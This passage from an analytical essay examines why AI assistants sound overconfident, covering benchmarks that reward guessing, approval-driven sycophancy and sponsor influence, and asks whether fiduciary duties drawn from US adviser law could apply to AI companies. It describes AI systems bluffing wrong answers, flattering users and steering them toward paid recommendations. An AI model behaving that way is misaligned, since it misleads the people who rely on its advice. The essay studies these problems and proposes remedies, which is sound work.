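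Their argument begins with the training of the base model. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a wrong date looks as plausible to the model as the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

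More generally, they prove that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. A model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

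| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if a wrong answer costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Admit ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the model that bluffs scores ten points higher. If a wrong answer loses *w* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). With no penalty that threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. A one-point penalty raises it to 50%, and a three-point penalty to 75%.

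Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which would presumably prefer an explanation other than its revenue. That's a reason to look closely at the argument, but the arithmetic is correct regardless of who does it, and it applies equally to a university or a nonprofit.

The argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it sounds sure. A model that wrote "possibly March 7, but I'm guessing" would normally earn the same point as one that wrote "March 7". Raters favor unhedged answers and reward models score them higher, which better explains the tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two causes.

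The guessing could also have a commercial motive, because a company may want a high benchmark score to attract customers. The aim would be to win new users, as it was for Raging Bull, so the motive would exist even if no customer ever renewed.

Kalai and colleagues want the field's dominant tests to stop penalizing admissions of ignorance, and there has been some progress. The October 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If that 5% depends directly on the hallucination rate, the bluffing model above would earn 7 of the 15 points and the honest one 11. But another 10% of the index comes from a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, and the original exam gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

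Developers could also train for calibration directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that this cut one model's overconfidence from 52 percentage points to less than 5, while its accuracy stayed at about 35%. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained well-calibrated information about whether an answer was right, but their stated confidence hardly followed it. It is therefore becoming harder for companies to excuse an overconfident assistant by saying they don't know how to fix it, though a company might neglect the fix because of its benchmarks, its users or a lack of interest.

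### Comparisons that could separate the causes

If revenue from users were the main cause, overconfidence should be worst at the companies that depend on it most. The hallucination rates don't follow that pattern. Of the June rates quoted, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest, at 94%, and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, had the lowest, at 28%. GPT-5.5's rate was far higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, which would fit the idea that running ads makes overconfidence worse, but the 4% rates later in the year were for models from Google, the company with the longest history of selling ads. Google also made the worst model in ConfidenceBench and one of the models tied for best.

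This is good evidence against revenue as the dominant cause, but not against a smaller effect. Companies differ in their data, methods and model sizes, and any of these differences could hide a few points of overconfidence due to revenue. Separating the causes requires comparisons in which little besides the pressure to earn revenue changes.

| Comparison | What it would isolate | Has anyone done it? |
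|---|---|---|
| One model with and without a sponsor's instruction | Obedience to a paying company | Yes, including Wu and colleagues |
| A base model and the assistant made from it | Post-training, whatever its motive | Yes, for sycophancy in small open models |
| Training with and without a reward for users' approval | The pursuit of approval | Yes, with simulated users |
| Training with and without a penalty for misplaced confidence | What developers choose to reward | Yes, on a small scale |
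| One model on an ad-funded plan and an ad-free plan | Product settings that depend on ads | Apparently not |
| One model in a consumer app and a business product | Product settings meant to retain consumers | Apparently not |
| A confident and a cautious version for random subscribers | Whether certainty earns renewals | No published result |

Saturn's comparison of free and paid assistants resembles the fifth row, but the two plans used different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 is smaller and cheaper to run than Claude Opus 5, so the 14-point gap probably reflects ability more than advertising. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) held the model constant and compared its answers with and without ads woven into them. The ads lowered the model's benchmark scores by about 2%. That comparison tests the effect of inserting an ad, not the effect of a company's wish to keep people reading.

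ChatGPT showed ads to free users in the United States before those in the European Union, which created a natural experiment. During that gap, someone could have asked both versions the same few hundred questions every week and compared how confident the answers sounded. Kaiser and Schulze used the gap to study visits to shops, but not the wording of answers.

Even a careful comparison of plans or products could miss the effect, because they may share one underlying model. If thumbs-up ratings from consumers had made that model overconfident, businesses would get the same model and the comparison would show no difference. To detect an effect of training, researchers need to compare models trained with different rewards, and only the companies can train them at full scale.

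The last comparison in the table also requires a company to run it, but it would be cheap. A company could randomly give one group of subscribers an assistant that states its doubts as well-founded ranges, and another group an equally accurate assistant that leaves the ranges out. If 95% of subscribers normally renew each month, about 30,000 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a percentage point in the renewal rate. The company would need to follow both groups for much longer than a month to count those who leave late.

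## What duties do human advisers owe, and do the duties work?

Nobody can yet say how much of an AI assistant's overconfidence comes from its maker's pursuit of revenue. US law imposes a fiduciary duty on human investment advisers without requiring that kind of proof, and an adviser can breach it without meaning any harm. It includes a *duty of loyalty*, which forbids advisers to put their own or a third party's interests above the client's, and a *duty of care*, which requires competent and informed advice.

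Two Supreme Court cases did much to settle who owes this duty, and both concerned newsletters.

### A newsletter that traded ahead of its readers

Capital Gains Research Bureau sent a monthly stock letter to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, the firm bought a stock, recommended it to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own shares at a profit when the price rose a few days later. This practice is known as *scalping*. The firm did not tell subscribers about these trades.

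The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, asked for a court order to make the firm disclose such trades. Two lower courts refused because the SEC hadn't shown that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the SEC in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963), holding that the SEC didn't have to prove either.

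An adviser who plans to sell next week has a reason to choose stocks that will jump when thousands of readers buy them, even if other stocks would do better over ten years. The adviser may not notice this temptation. The justices concluded that Congress had wanted to eliminate, or at least expose, conflicts that could sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously", so it made no difference whether the firm believed in its picks.

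The justices relied partly on *Ridgely v. Keene*, a 1909 New York case that Facciolo (2014) describes in more detail in *Do I Have a Bridge for You*. Some stockbrokers agreed to pay a newsletter publisher to promote a railroad's shares. Clients bought more than 100,000 shares, but the brokers refused to pay, and the publisher sued. The court would not enforce the agreement and called the publisher's belief in the advice "wholly immaterial".

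Under this rule, an adviser who hides a conflict of interest can't use sincerity as a defense. That matters because many conflicted advisers are probably sincere, like the Canadian advisers who bought the same expensive funds as their clients. The rule would matter for AI companies too, because an assistant can learn to please users without anyone at the company asking it to.

But the order the SEC won required only disclosure, which does not reliably improve advice and can make it worse. The ruling also concerned profits from trading, not subscription fees. The study that led Congress to pass the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 raised concerns about any financial benefit to the adviser "other than the fee for his advice". Under a code of ethics appended to that study, advisers should be paid only by direct charges to clients. The $18 subscription met that standard. A duty based on the same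 idea would apply readily to an AI company's revenue from advertising or commissions, but much less obviously to its need for subscription renewals.

### A barred adviser who could still publish

Christopher Lowe ran an investment advice company and had been convicted of misappropriating a client's money, tampering with evidence to cover up a fraud, and stealing from a bank. In 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser. Lowe kept publishing newsletters, the largest of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC went to court to stop them.

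In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part sided with Lowe, who published an investment newsletter. Five held that he was not an investment adviser under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act exempts genuine publications "of general and regular circulation", and the five read the Act as covering people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", whereas Lowe sent all his readers the same newsletter. The other three thought he was an adviser, but that banning him from publishing would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

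The exemption doesn't let newsletters cheat their readers. The five justices limited it to disinterested commentary rather than paid promotion, and pointed out that other fraud laws still applied.

Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers, a service that has a lot in common with a chatbot. A lower court had banned him from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person. He did not challenge the ban on a hotline for personal advice, so the Supreme Court never had to rule on it.

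### Brokers on either side of a state border

Brokers have traditionally owed their clients weaker duties than investment advisers have, because lawmakers saw brokers as merely carrying out clients' orders. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) explains that brokers had to treat customers fairly and recommend "suitable" products. If several products were suitable, a broker could recommend the one that paid the highest commission. The SEC introduced a stricter rule, Regulation Best Interest, in June 2020, but the evidence below predates it.

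Courts in some states had ruled that brokers were fiduciaries. Bhattacharya and colleagues used this difference between states to measure the duty's effect. They obtained records of every deferred annuity that one of the five largest US sellers sold from 2013 to 2015. (A deferred annuity is a retirement product that builds up savings first and pays them out later.) They compared sales in neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders where brokers' duties differed.

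Neighboring states differ in other ways, so the researchers needed a control group. They used people registered as both brokers and investment advisers, who owe a fiduciary duty under federal law in every state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annuities brokers sell return 3.0% a year where they have no fiduciary duty and 3.4% across the border where they do. If the control group's annuities return 3.3% and 3.45% in the same two states, then 0.15 points of the brokers' 0.4-point improvement probably come from something other than the duty, and the remaining 0.25 points are the duty's estimated effect.

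In the version published in *Econometrica* by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), the estimated rise in risk-adjusted returns was also 0.25 percentage points. If an annuity would otherwise earn 3% a year, an extra 0.25 points on $100,000 adds about $9,000 over 20 years. Brokers with the duty sold fewer variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds, and the ones they did sell offered more and better-rated funds.

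This is better evidence than Schoar's comparison of brokers with fiduciary advisers, because the border study compares brokers with brokers.

The duty also reduced the number of broker firms entering the market by 16%. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence that advice improved, contrary to opponents' argument that fiduciary rules add legal and training expenses without improving it. Their model suggests that most of the exits came from higher fixed costs, because firms that faced only a penalty for bad advice would usually have found it more profitable to improve the advice than to leave. In their simulations, stricter duties kept improving advice but also drove out more firms.

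Clients didn't have to know about the duty to benefit from it. Most can't tell a broker from an adviser, and many assume everyone who gives financial advice is a fiduciary. But a client who loses money can complain, go to arbitration or sometimes sue, and may find out only then what the broker owed. The risk of such claims gives brokers a reason to be careful with all their clients. This is an advantage over disclosure, which clients have to interpret themselves.

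### A federal rule that changed sales before a court struck it down

In 2015 the US Department of Labor, which oversees workplace retirement plans, proposed a rule that would make brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. It issued the rule in 2016 and delayed enforcement in 2017, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. Many firms had already begun to comply.

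*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2020) studies variable annuities and, unusually, includes data on the commission for each product. The average commission was 6% of the money invested, or $6,000 on a $100,000 sale. Annuities with annual expenses one percentage point higher typically paid commissions 1.9 points higher. On a $100,000 sale, a broker would therefore earn about $1,900 more by recommending an annuity that cost the client about $1,000 more every year.

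Egan and colleagues estimate that annuity sales were roughly four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. A commission one standard deviation (2.4 percentage points) higher was associated with 38% more sales. The pattern also appeared among versions of the same annuity with different expenses and commissions, and firms that sold expensive annuities drew more complaints. Both findings count against the possibility that brokers were paid more for selling annuities with hidden advantages that investors wanted.

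After the Labor Department proposed its rule, sales of the most expensive quarter of annuities fell by 52%. Insurers offered relatively more low-cost products, and investors' risk-adjusted returns rose by up to about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is close to the border study's figure of 0.25, although the methods and products differed.

The rule applied in every state at once, so Egan and colleagues had no unaffected state for comparison and instead compared expensive annuities with cheap ones. Anything else that hurt expensive annuities at that time could have inflated the result. The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents the annuity industry, objected that sales had fallen for several other reasons, including the pandemic, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* (2020). The pandemic can't explain the 52% fall, which took place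 between early 2015 and early 2016.

Total sales of variable annuities also fell, by 19%. The industry had warned that brokers would drop customers with modest savings. Egan and colleagues found no sign that less wealthy investors lost service disproportionately, but they accept that the rule pushed some people out of the market. They calculate that investors still gained on average unless the returns of those pushed out fell by more than 5.7 percentage points a year.

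Neither study shows whether a fiduciary duty reduces hype, because both recorded what people bought, not how sure the broker sounded. A broker could recommend a cheaper annuity because of the duty and still promise far too much about it.

### How contracts can weaken the duty

Facciolo thinks the debate over fiduciary duty has gone wrong because clients can agree to most of the conflicts the duty supposedly forbids. An agent who explains a conflict and deals fairly can usually get valid consent to it. In one New York case, a broker acting for the sellers of some shares also took money from the buyer. The court allowed this because the broker had told the sellers about the payment. But a court probably won't enforce a broadly worded agreement in which a client waives the agent's entire duty of loyalty in advance.

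Facciolo also objects that the federal duty is hard to enforce. Clients of investment advisers generally can't sue for damages under the 1940 Act, so enforcement falls mainly to the SEC and state regulators. When Facciolo wrote, the SEC was examining the typical adviser about once every eleven years. Facciolo would ban particular conflicts.

In the border study, the brokers' duties came from state courts, and clients could seek compensation. The study is therefore good evidence that duties work when clients can enforce them, but much weaker evidence that they work when enforcement depends on a busy regulator. Even clients with the right to sue can't use it if they never discover the bad advice, which is the usual difficulty with a credence good.

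Consent would be an even bigger problem with a chatbot. A human adviser at least has to explain a particular conflict of interest to a particular client. An AI company could put a sentence about its business model in the terms of service, and millions of people would accept it without reading it.

### Is a chatbot a newsletter or a hotline?

Like a newspaper, a chatbot is available to almost anyone, but it writes each answer for one person. If a user describes her savings and asks which funds to sell, the reply looks very much like "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns".

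| | Lowe's newsletter | A hotline for personal advice | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any subscriber | Any subscriber | Almost anyone |
| Does the advice depend on the customer's circumstances? | No | Yes | Yes, if the user describes them |
| Is investment advice the main business? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position under *Lowe* | Exempt | Banned by a lower court, and Lowe didn't challenge the ban | Undecided |

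The justices' reason for exempting newsletters also fits a chatbot badly. They thought that publications sold on the open market did not carry the dangers of deception found in personal communications. Any rival or journalist can buy a newsletter and criticize its advice. Usually only Suzy sees what the chatbot told her, although researchers can ask it similar questions.

There are also good arguments that the 1940 Act doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot. The Act applies to people in the business of giving advice about securities, such as stocks and bonds, for compensation. An AI company can reply that it sells a writing and research tool, and that users of the free version pay nothing. A court would have to decide whether advertising revenue counts as compensation. The company could also claim that its chatbot's answers are protected speech, a question the *Lowe* majority avoided.

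In any case, the Act would cover only part of Suzy's problem. Social Security isn't legally a security, so a person or chatbot that only tells her when to claim it isn't giving investment advice under the Act, even though the wrong answer could cost her more than an expensive fund would.

### Can a chatbot's manner create a duty?

In the April 2026 article *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, William Marks argues that courts could find that some AI systems create fiduciary duties, without new legislation. Marks starts from an older proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries for their users' information, and argues that it failed because people don't give a platform a defined task or depend on it as they would on a professional. But companies do market AI systems as advisers and therapists, and encourage that kind of trust.

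Marks would have courts look at how a company designs and markets a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. The company that offers the system to users would owe the duty, but only for the role the system took on. A chatbot sold as a retirement planner would create a much stronger claim than a general assistant that happens to answer a question about pensions. A chatbot could also help create the duty by what it says, for example by telling Suzy that she can rely on it as her adviser.

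This approach gives companies a reason to avoid hype, because exaggerating an assistant's expertise would make it easier for a court to find a duty. But it may poorly protect users who trust a modest-sounding chatbot too much. Marks recognizes that users sometimes credit a system with authority it was never presented as having. The case for a duty is presumably weakest there, though these users can lose just as much money. Companies might also respond only by adding disclaimers. Marks anticipates this and argues that standard terms of service should not be able to cancel the duty.

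The opposing view is that a chatbot is a product, and companies don't owe loyalty to the people who use their products. A toaster manufacturer must make its toasters safe, but doesn't have to tell customers that a rival's toaster would suit them better. According to *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, AI developers currently have no inherent fiduciary relationship with the people who use their systems, although a bank or law firm that uses AI to serve its own clients still owes them its usual duties.

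ZwillGen doesn't think product liability is enough. It deals with defects and safety, but an assistant could be safe, work as its maker intended, and still put the maker's profit ahead of the user. ZwillGen suggests that lawmakers could extend fiduciary duties to developers or widen the meaning of a product defect to include disloyal design.

ZwillGen is more convincing about what the law requires now, and Marks about why that might change. Courts have recognized fiduciary relationships in new settings before, and a company that invites people to trust its assistant with their savings would find it harder to deny such a duty than a toaster manufacturer would. Cohen (2026) reports in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Muse are all moving into personal finance. The president of Osaic, a firm that works with human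 advisers, says in the article that she would never give an "unregulated AI tool" her bank details.

### The law in late 2026

The SEC came closest to a rule on this problem in July 2023, when it proposed requirements for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive data analytics, including AI, to interact with investors. The proposal aimed to stop firms from using the technology to steer investors toward choices that helped the firm at the investor's expense, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025).

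The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that the agency doesn't intend to finalize any of them and would have to issue a new proposal to try again. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, which had objected to the "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", welcomed the withdrawal. The withdrawal matters less for general-purpose chatbots than it might seem, because the rule would have covered only brokers and investment advisers. It would have applied to ChatGPT only if OpenAI counted as one of those.

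Since then, US officials have mostly asked questions. In June 2026, Democrats on a House committee pressed the SEC's chairman for the agency's view of investment advice from AI agents and raised the issue of AI developers' accountability, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. In October, The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported that the SEC official in charge of investment management had told advisers not to wait for AI guidance. In December, New York regulators wanted to know who was paying for AI assistants' recommendations of credit cards and bank accounts, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). That inquiry is about commission-like payments rather than the need to keep users.

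US retirement law might reach further than securities law. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) defines fiduciaries partly by what they do. ZwillGen notes that a company can become one by giving investment advice on a retirement plan for a fee, even without a one-to-one professional relationship with each saver. An AI company could argue that Suzy's subscription isn't a fee for investment advice because it also pays for recipes and emails. The Labor Department again proposed a broader definition of a fiduciary in 2023, but federal courts in Texas suspended the resulting rule in July 2024, before it took effect.

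Ordinary consumer law applies whether or not a company is a fiduciary. The FTC could act against an AI company that made false claims about its assistant, as it did against Raging Bull over earnings claims. But a ban on deception is narrower than a duty of loyalty. It doesn't generally require a company to send Suzy to a human planner when that would be better for her.

Britain's position is clearer, though not everyone accepts it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms there, says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, but tools built to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, a senior FCA official, asked AI companies in October to add clear and consistent disclaimers, but set no deadline. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026)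 reports that Rusu also said the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was becoming blurred.

Many people in Britain don't know which side of that boundary they are on. More than a quarter of consumers there trust AI for financial advice, according to FCA research cited in PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026). In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly said that someone who took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal recourse. A good disclaimer could correct that mistake, but it wouldn't give anyone a remedy or make the advice better.

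In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Gareth Fatchett (2026) rejects the FCA's view that people who use these chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. He says he tested that view by asking several widely available AI models for specific financial advice. The FCA seems unlikely to change its position soon. According to *Advice Without an Adviser* (Brinsa, 2026), the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned and published in July, proposed neither AI-specific rules nor a new boundary. It favoured existing rules for financial firms, which do little for someone whose chatbot comes from a company outside the FCA's remit.

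The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about particular financial products. A recommendation counts as personal if the adviser presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances, but not if it goes only to the public. *Lowe* drew a similar line between newsletters and personal advice. Under the EU definition, a chatbot that asks about someone's savings and then recommends a fund looks more like an adviser than a newspaper, while one that explains how index funds work does not.

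## What would a duty of loyalty for an AI assistant require?

Even if a court decided that a chatbot was Suzy's adviser, the company behind it would have to work out what loyalty meant in practice. A human adviser can put a client first by turning down a commission. An AI company would have to change how it trains its model, which version it releases and how it uses people's reactions. Scholars have been working toward such a duty for over a decade, though they began with personal data rather than advice.

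### From personal data to advice

The law professor Jack Balkin (2015) proposed treating many online companies as *information fiduciaries*. Doctors and lawyers owe special duties over what clients tell them, because clients can't monitor them and have to trust them. Balkin argued that online companies are in a similar position, since they keep their operations secret and encourage users to trust them. He accepted that the companies' duties might be more limited than a doctor's.

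This idea does little to prevent hype. It would stop a company from misusing what Suzy said about her spouse's illness, but the company could still tell her, with unjustified certainty, to claim her pension now.

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) shifted the focus to the assistant's own conduct. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes them visible and puts users' interests first. They hoped loyal products would appeal to customers, and considered remedies ranging from market forces to strong regulation. Market forces alone seem unlikely to work for credence goods such as AI advice, because users can't easily tell which assistant is loyal.

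*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for designers. The designer decides what the system is for and whose interests count, then assesses those people's best interests and decides how to weigh them when they differ. Loyalty means aligning the system with the interests assessed, and care means following good professional practice. Whether an assistant counts as loyal therefore depends on how the designer assesses those interests. If a designer measured Suzy's interests by how much she liked the answers, an assistant that flattered her would count as loyal.

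Benthall and Shekman also explain that courts make such broad duties usable by deriving narrower *subsidiary duties* from them. In trust law, for example, the duty of care includes a "prudent investor rule", which holds trustees to accepted standards for managing a portfolio. AI assistants would need similarly specific rules.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, looked for rules of loyalty in agency law, which bars people who act on a client's behalf from profiting from the client's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the client, or using the client's confidential information for their own ends. These rules would clearly cover an assistant that takes a kickback on a flight. They fit overconfidence poorly, because an assistant that sounds too sure takes nothing from the user. Kolt comments that translating loyalty into rules for AI is, on some level, the *alignment problem*,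 the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Kolt also points out that human agents tend to fail their clients because of their motives, whereas AI agents often fail because they aren't competent at the task. The same bad answer could breach different duties, depending on its cause. If an assistant presents guesses as fact because the usual benchmarks reward guessing, its maker has fallen short on the duty of care. The maker is disloyal if it knows about the problem and leaves it alone because confident answers bring people back.

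### Three proposals from 2026

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange derives four duties for AI developers. Jacob Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes "fiduciary design" as a principle for chatbots. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King, deals with *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks such as booking a trip instead of only answering questions.

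| | Lange | Erickson | Genasci Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Whoever controls the assistant's training, monitoring and updates | The companies that design and deploy the assistant | The companies that train or deploy the agent |
| When it begins | When the design invites users to rely on the assistant, and they reasonably do | When the company designs the assistant to behave like a human adviser | When the agent acts on the user's behalf with delegated authority |
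| What it mainly forbids | Letting the company's interest in engagement override the user's interests | Hidden conflicts, and engagement at the user's expense | Hidden commercial ties, harmful steering, and other uses of the user's data without consent |
| Who enforces it | The company's internal structures, with independent review | Left open | Mainly federal regulators, under a new statute |

Lange deals most directly with retention. In this account, a company has no conflict of interest when it trains on signals that track whether users benefit. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute for those signals, so relying on them raises a question of competence. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the company knows that the scores are misleading and doesn't correct them because that would reduce engagement. Training on metrics tied to retention or revenue is enough to create a conflict.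 By this standard, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the April 2025 update looks like a failure of care. Choosing that version because people came back to it more often, as unnamed employees suggested OpenAI did, would look like disloyalty.

Users wouldn't have to show that the conflict had harmed them. Lange compares the company to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture that also profits the trustee. That investment is a breach even if the venture succeeds.

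A company must eliminate such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralize the conflict, and if that also proves impossible, it must stop the conflicted activity. No subscription business can eliminate its interest in renewals, so Lange proposes four ways to neutralize it:

- separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide how the assistant treats users
- independent review of training and evaluation
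- records of the reasons for each decision
- identifiable people who answer for it

Lange doubts that these will be enough with current methods. A human adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a metric used in training affects the answers themselves. Presumably, developers would then have to stop optimizing for retention but could still offer an assistant.

The other three duties, care, candour and good faith, also matter for hype. Care includes an obligation to look for harm, so a company that could detect a pattern of harm and doesn't look is in breach. For hype, that would mean measuring how often confident advice turns out to be wrong. Candour means telling users what they need to know to protect themselves. A warning at sign-up that the assistant tends to agree with people isn't enough, because users forget it or assume that the current answer is an exception. Good faith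 limits the grounds on which a company may change an assistant that people already rely on.

Lange's duty of loyalty has a loophole because it bars a company from acting on commercial factors only where doing so "exclusively trades" users' interests against the company's own. A company could therefore defend a more confident style by arguing that it also makes answers easier to read. Lange also proposes internal structures instead of legal remedies, and acknowledges that a company might adopt those structures without removing the conflict of interest.

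Erickson argues that an assistant owes users loyalty because it seems attentive and competent to advise, which invites the kind of trust people place in professionals. An assistant whose maker had taken money from payday lenders would have to mention this when someone asked about small-business loans. If the conflict were serious enough, it might have to decline to answer. Erickson would let companies pursue engagement only where this doesn't conflict with the user's interests, and expects a loyal assistant to admit uncertainty on complex questions.

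As with Marks's approach, this could fail people who trust a modest-sounding chatbot too much. Disclosure is also a weak remedy for a permanent conflict of interest. If every answer began with a note that the company earns more when users renew, people would soon stop reading the note.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent. They would also forbid steering that materially undermines the user's interests, such as booking an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Companies would need informed consent to use data from an agent's tasks for any other purpose, including training, and the user's approval before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions. The duty would start in sectors such as finance and healthcare and, as under the US retirement law ERISA, apply to a company only to the extent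 that it performs the relevant function. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect judges to create this duty on their own, but Marks thinks courts could.

They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users can't see most breaches and typically lose little from each one. Someone who overpays $40 for a hotel is unlikely to sue even if they find out.

This is the easiest of the three proposals to turn into law, but it would miss most hype. If Suzy asks a chatbot whether to claim her pension, it only gives her text, and she makes the decision. The duty would begin only if she asked an agent to file the claim for her, and by then the bad advice might already have influenced her decision.

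### Four clauses against hype

None of the three proposals sets a measurable limit on how sure an assistant may sound. The following invented clauses illustrate what such subsidiary duties might look like.

1. Confidence: when the assistant gives advice, its stated confidence must match its measured accuracy on questions of that kind to within five percentage points.
2. Reward: no reward signal, and no test for choosing between versions, may favor return visits over correctness in advice.
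3. Sponsorship: no payment may change what the assistant recommends, how it describes the options or which options it leaves out.
4. Referral: the assistant must refer the user to a suitable professional when a decision is hard to reverse, the possible loss is large, and the answer depends on facts the assistant can't establish.

A company could evade the confidence clause by never giving percentages, so a flat "claim now" would have to count as high confidence, perhaps 95%. Even then, well-calibrated advice can be bad advice. Suppose waiting is better for 60% of the people who ask. An assistant that told all of them "there's a 60% chance that waiting is better for you" would be perfectly calibrated, but it would ignore everything about Suzy's household. The assistant also needs a duty to ask for the facts most likely to change its answer. Benthall and Shekman include a similar duty, making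 adequate requests for user input, in their list of possible duties for AI assistants.

The reward clause is stricter than it looks. Suppose training combines a score for correctness with a score for users' approval, and approval has a share *w* of the total weight. The right answer leads by *c* on correctness, while a pleasing wrong answer leads by *a* on approval. The right answer gets the higher total only if

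(1 − w)c > wa, or w < c/(c + a)

In the earlier invented example for the GPT-4o update, *c* was 0.6 and *a* was 0.8, so approval could safely have up to about 43% of the weight. If the automated grader barely distinguishes right pension answers from wrong ones, *c* might be only 0.1, and the limit drops to 11%. If it can't distinguish them at all, any weight on approval favors the wrong answer. The same arithmetic applies to return visits. For credence goods, the clause therefore comes close to banning the use of approval or return visits to train advice.

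It has to cover release decisions as well as training, because A/B tests can also select for confidence.

The sponsorship clause goes further than the Stanford brief, which would seem to let a disclosed payment decide between two equally good funds. The clause wouldn't allow this, because the company taking the money would also be judging whether the funds were equally good. The clause also covers omissions, since an assistant can favor a sponsor without saying anything false.

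Referral could backfire if it sent Suzy to a salesperson on commission, so a "suitable" professional should be one who owes her a fiduciary duty, or a free public service where there is one. The conditions for referral also matter, because an assistant that ended every answer with "consult a professional" would be no use to the many people who can't afford one, and everyone else would learn to ignore the suggestion.

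### Suzy's question under the clauses

Suppose that Suzy, at 63, can draw $1,500 a month from Social Security now or $2,480 a month from age 70. Worked out as in Terzo's example, waiting pays off only if she lives to nearly 81. (This ignores inflation and interest.)

Her spouse's situation could matter more than that arithmetic. When one spouse dies, the survivor can generally keep the larger of the two checks. If Suzy's spouse earned more and dies soon, she could switch to the spouse's check, and she would have gained little by waiting for a bigger check of her own. If Suzy earned more and dies first, her spouse could keep her larger check, so waiting might pay off even if she never reached 81.

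Suzy tells the assistant that she is inclined to claim Social Security now. The assistant could call this a smart choice, promise that she'll come out ahead, and recommend an annuity from a company that pays for the mention. Or it could give her the break-even age and a well-founded estimate of her chance of reaching it, ask whether she or her spouse earned more and how healthy they both are, and explain how these facts could change the result. It could also suggest that she check her options with the Social Security office or a fee-only planner before she files.

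| Clause | "Claim now, you'll come out ahead" | "It depends on your spouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Breach if answers this definite are right much less than 95% of the time | Complies if its estimates are accurate over many users |
| Reward | Can't be judged from the answer | Can't be judged from the answer |
| Sponsorship | Breach if the payment is why the annuity appears | Complies |
| Referral | Breach | Complies |

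The first answer might still turn out to be right. If Suzy's spouse earned more and is very ill, claiming now could be her best option. The company would have breached its duties anyway, as Lange's trustee did even though the venture succeeded. The careful answer could also turn out badly, if Suzy follows it, waits, and dies at 72.

The careful answer also leaves her with two questions and a phone call to make when she wanted a decision, so she may well prefer an assistant that just tells her what to do.

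### Would shareholders come first?

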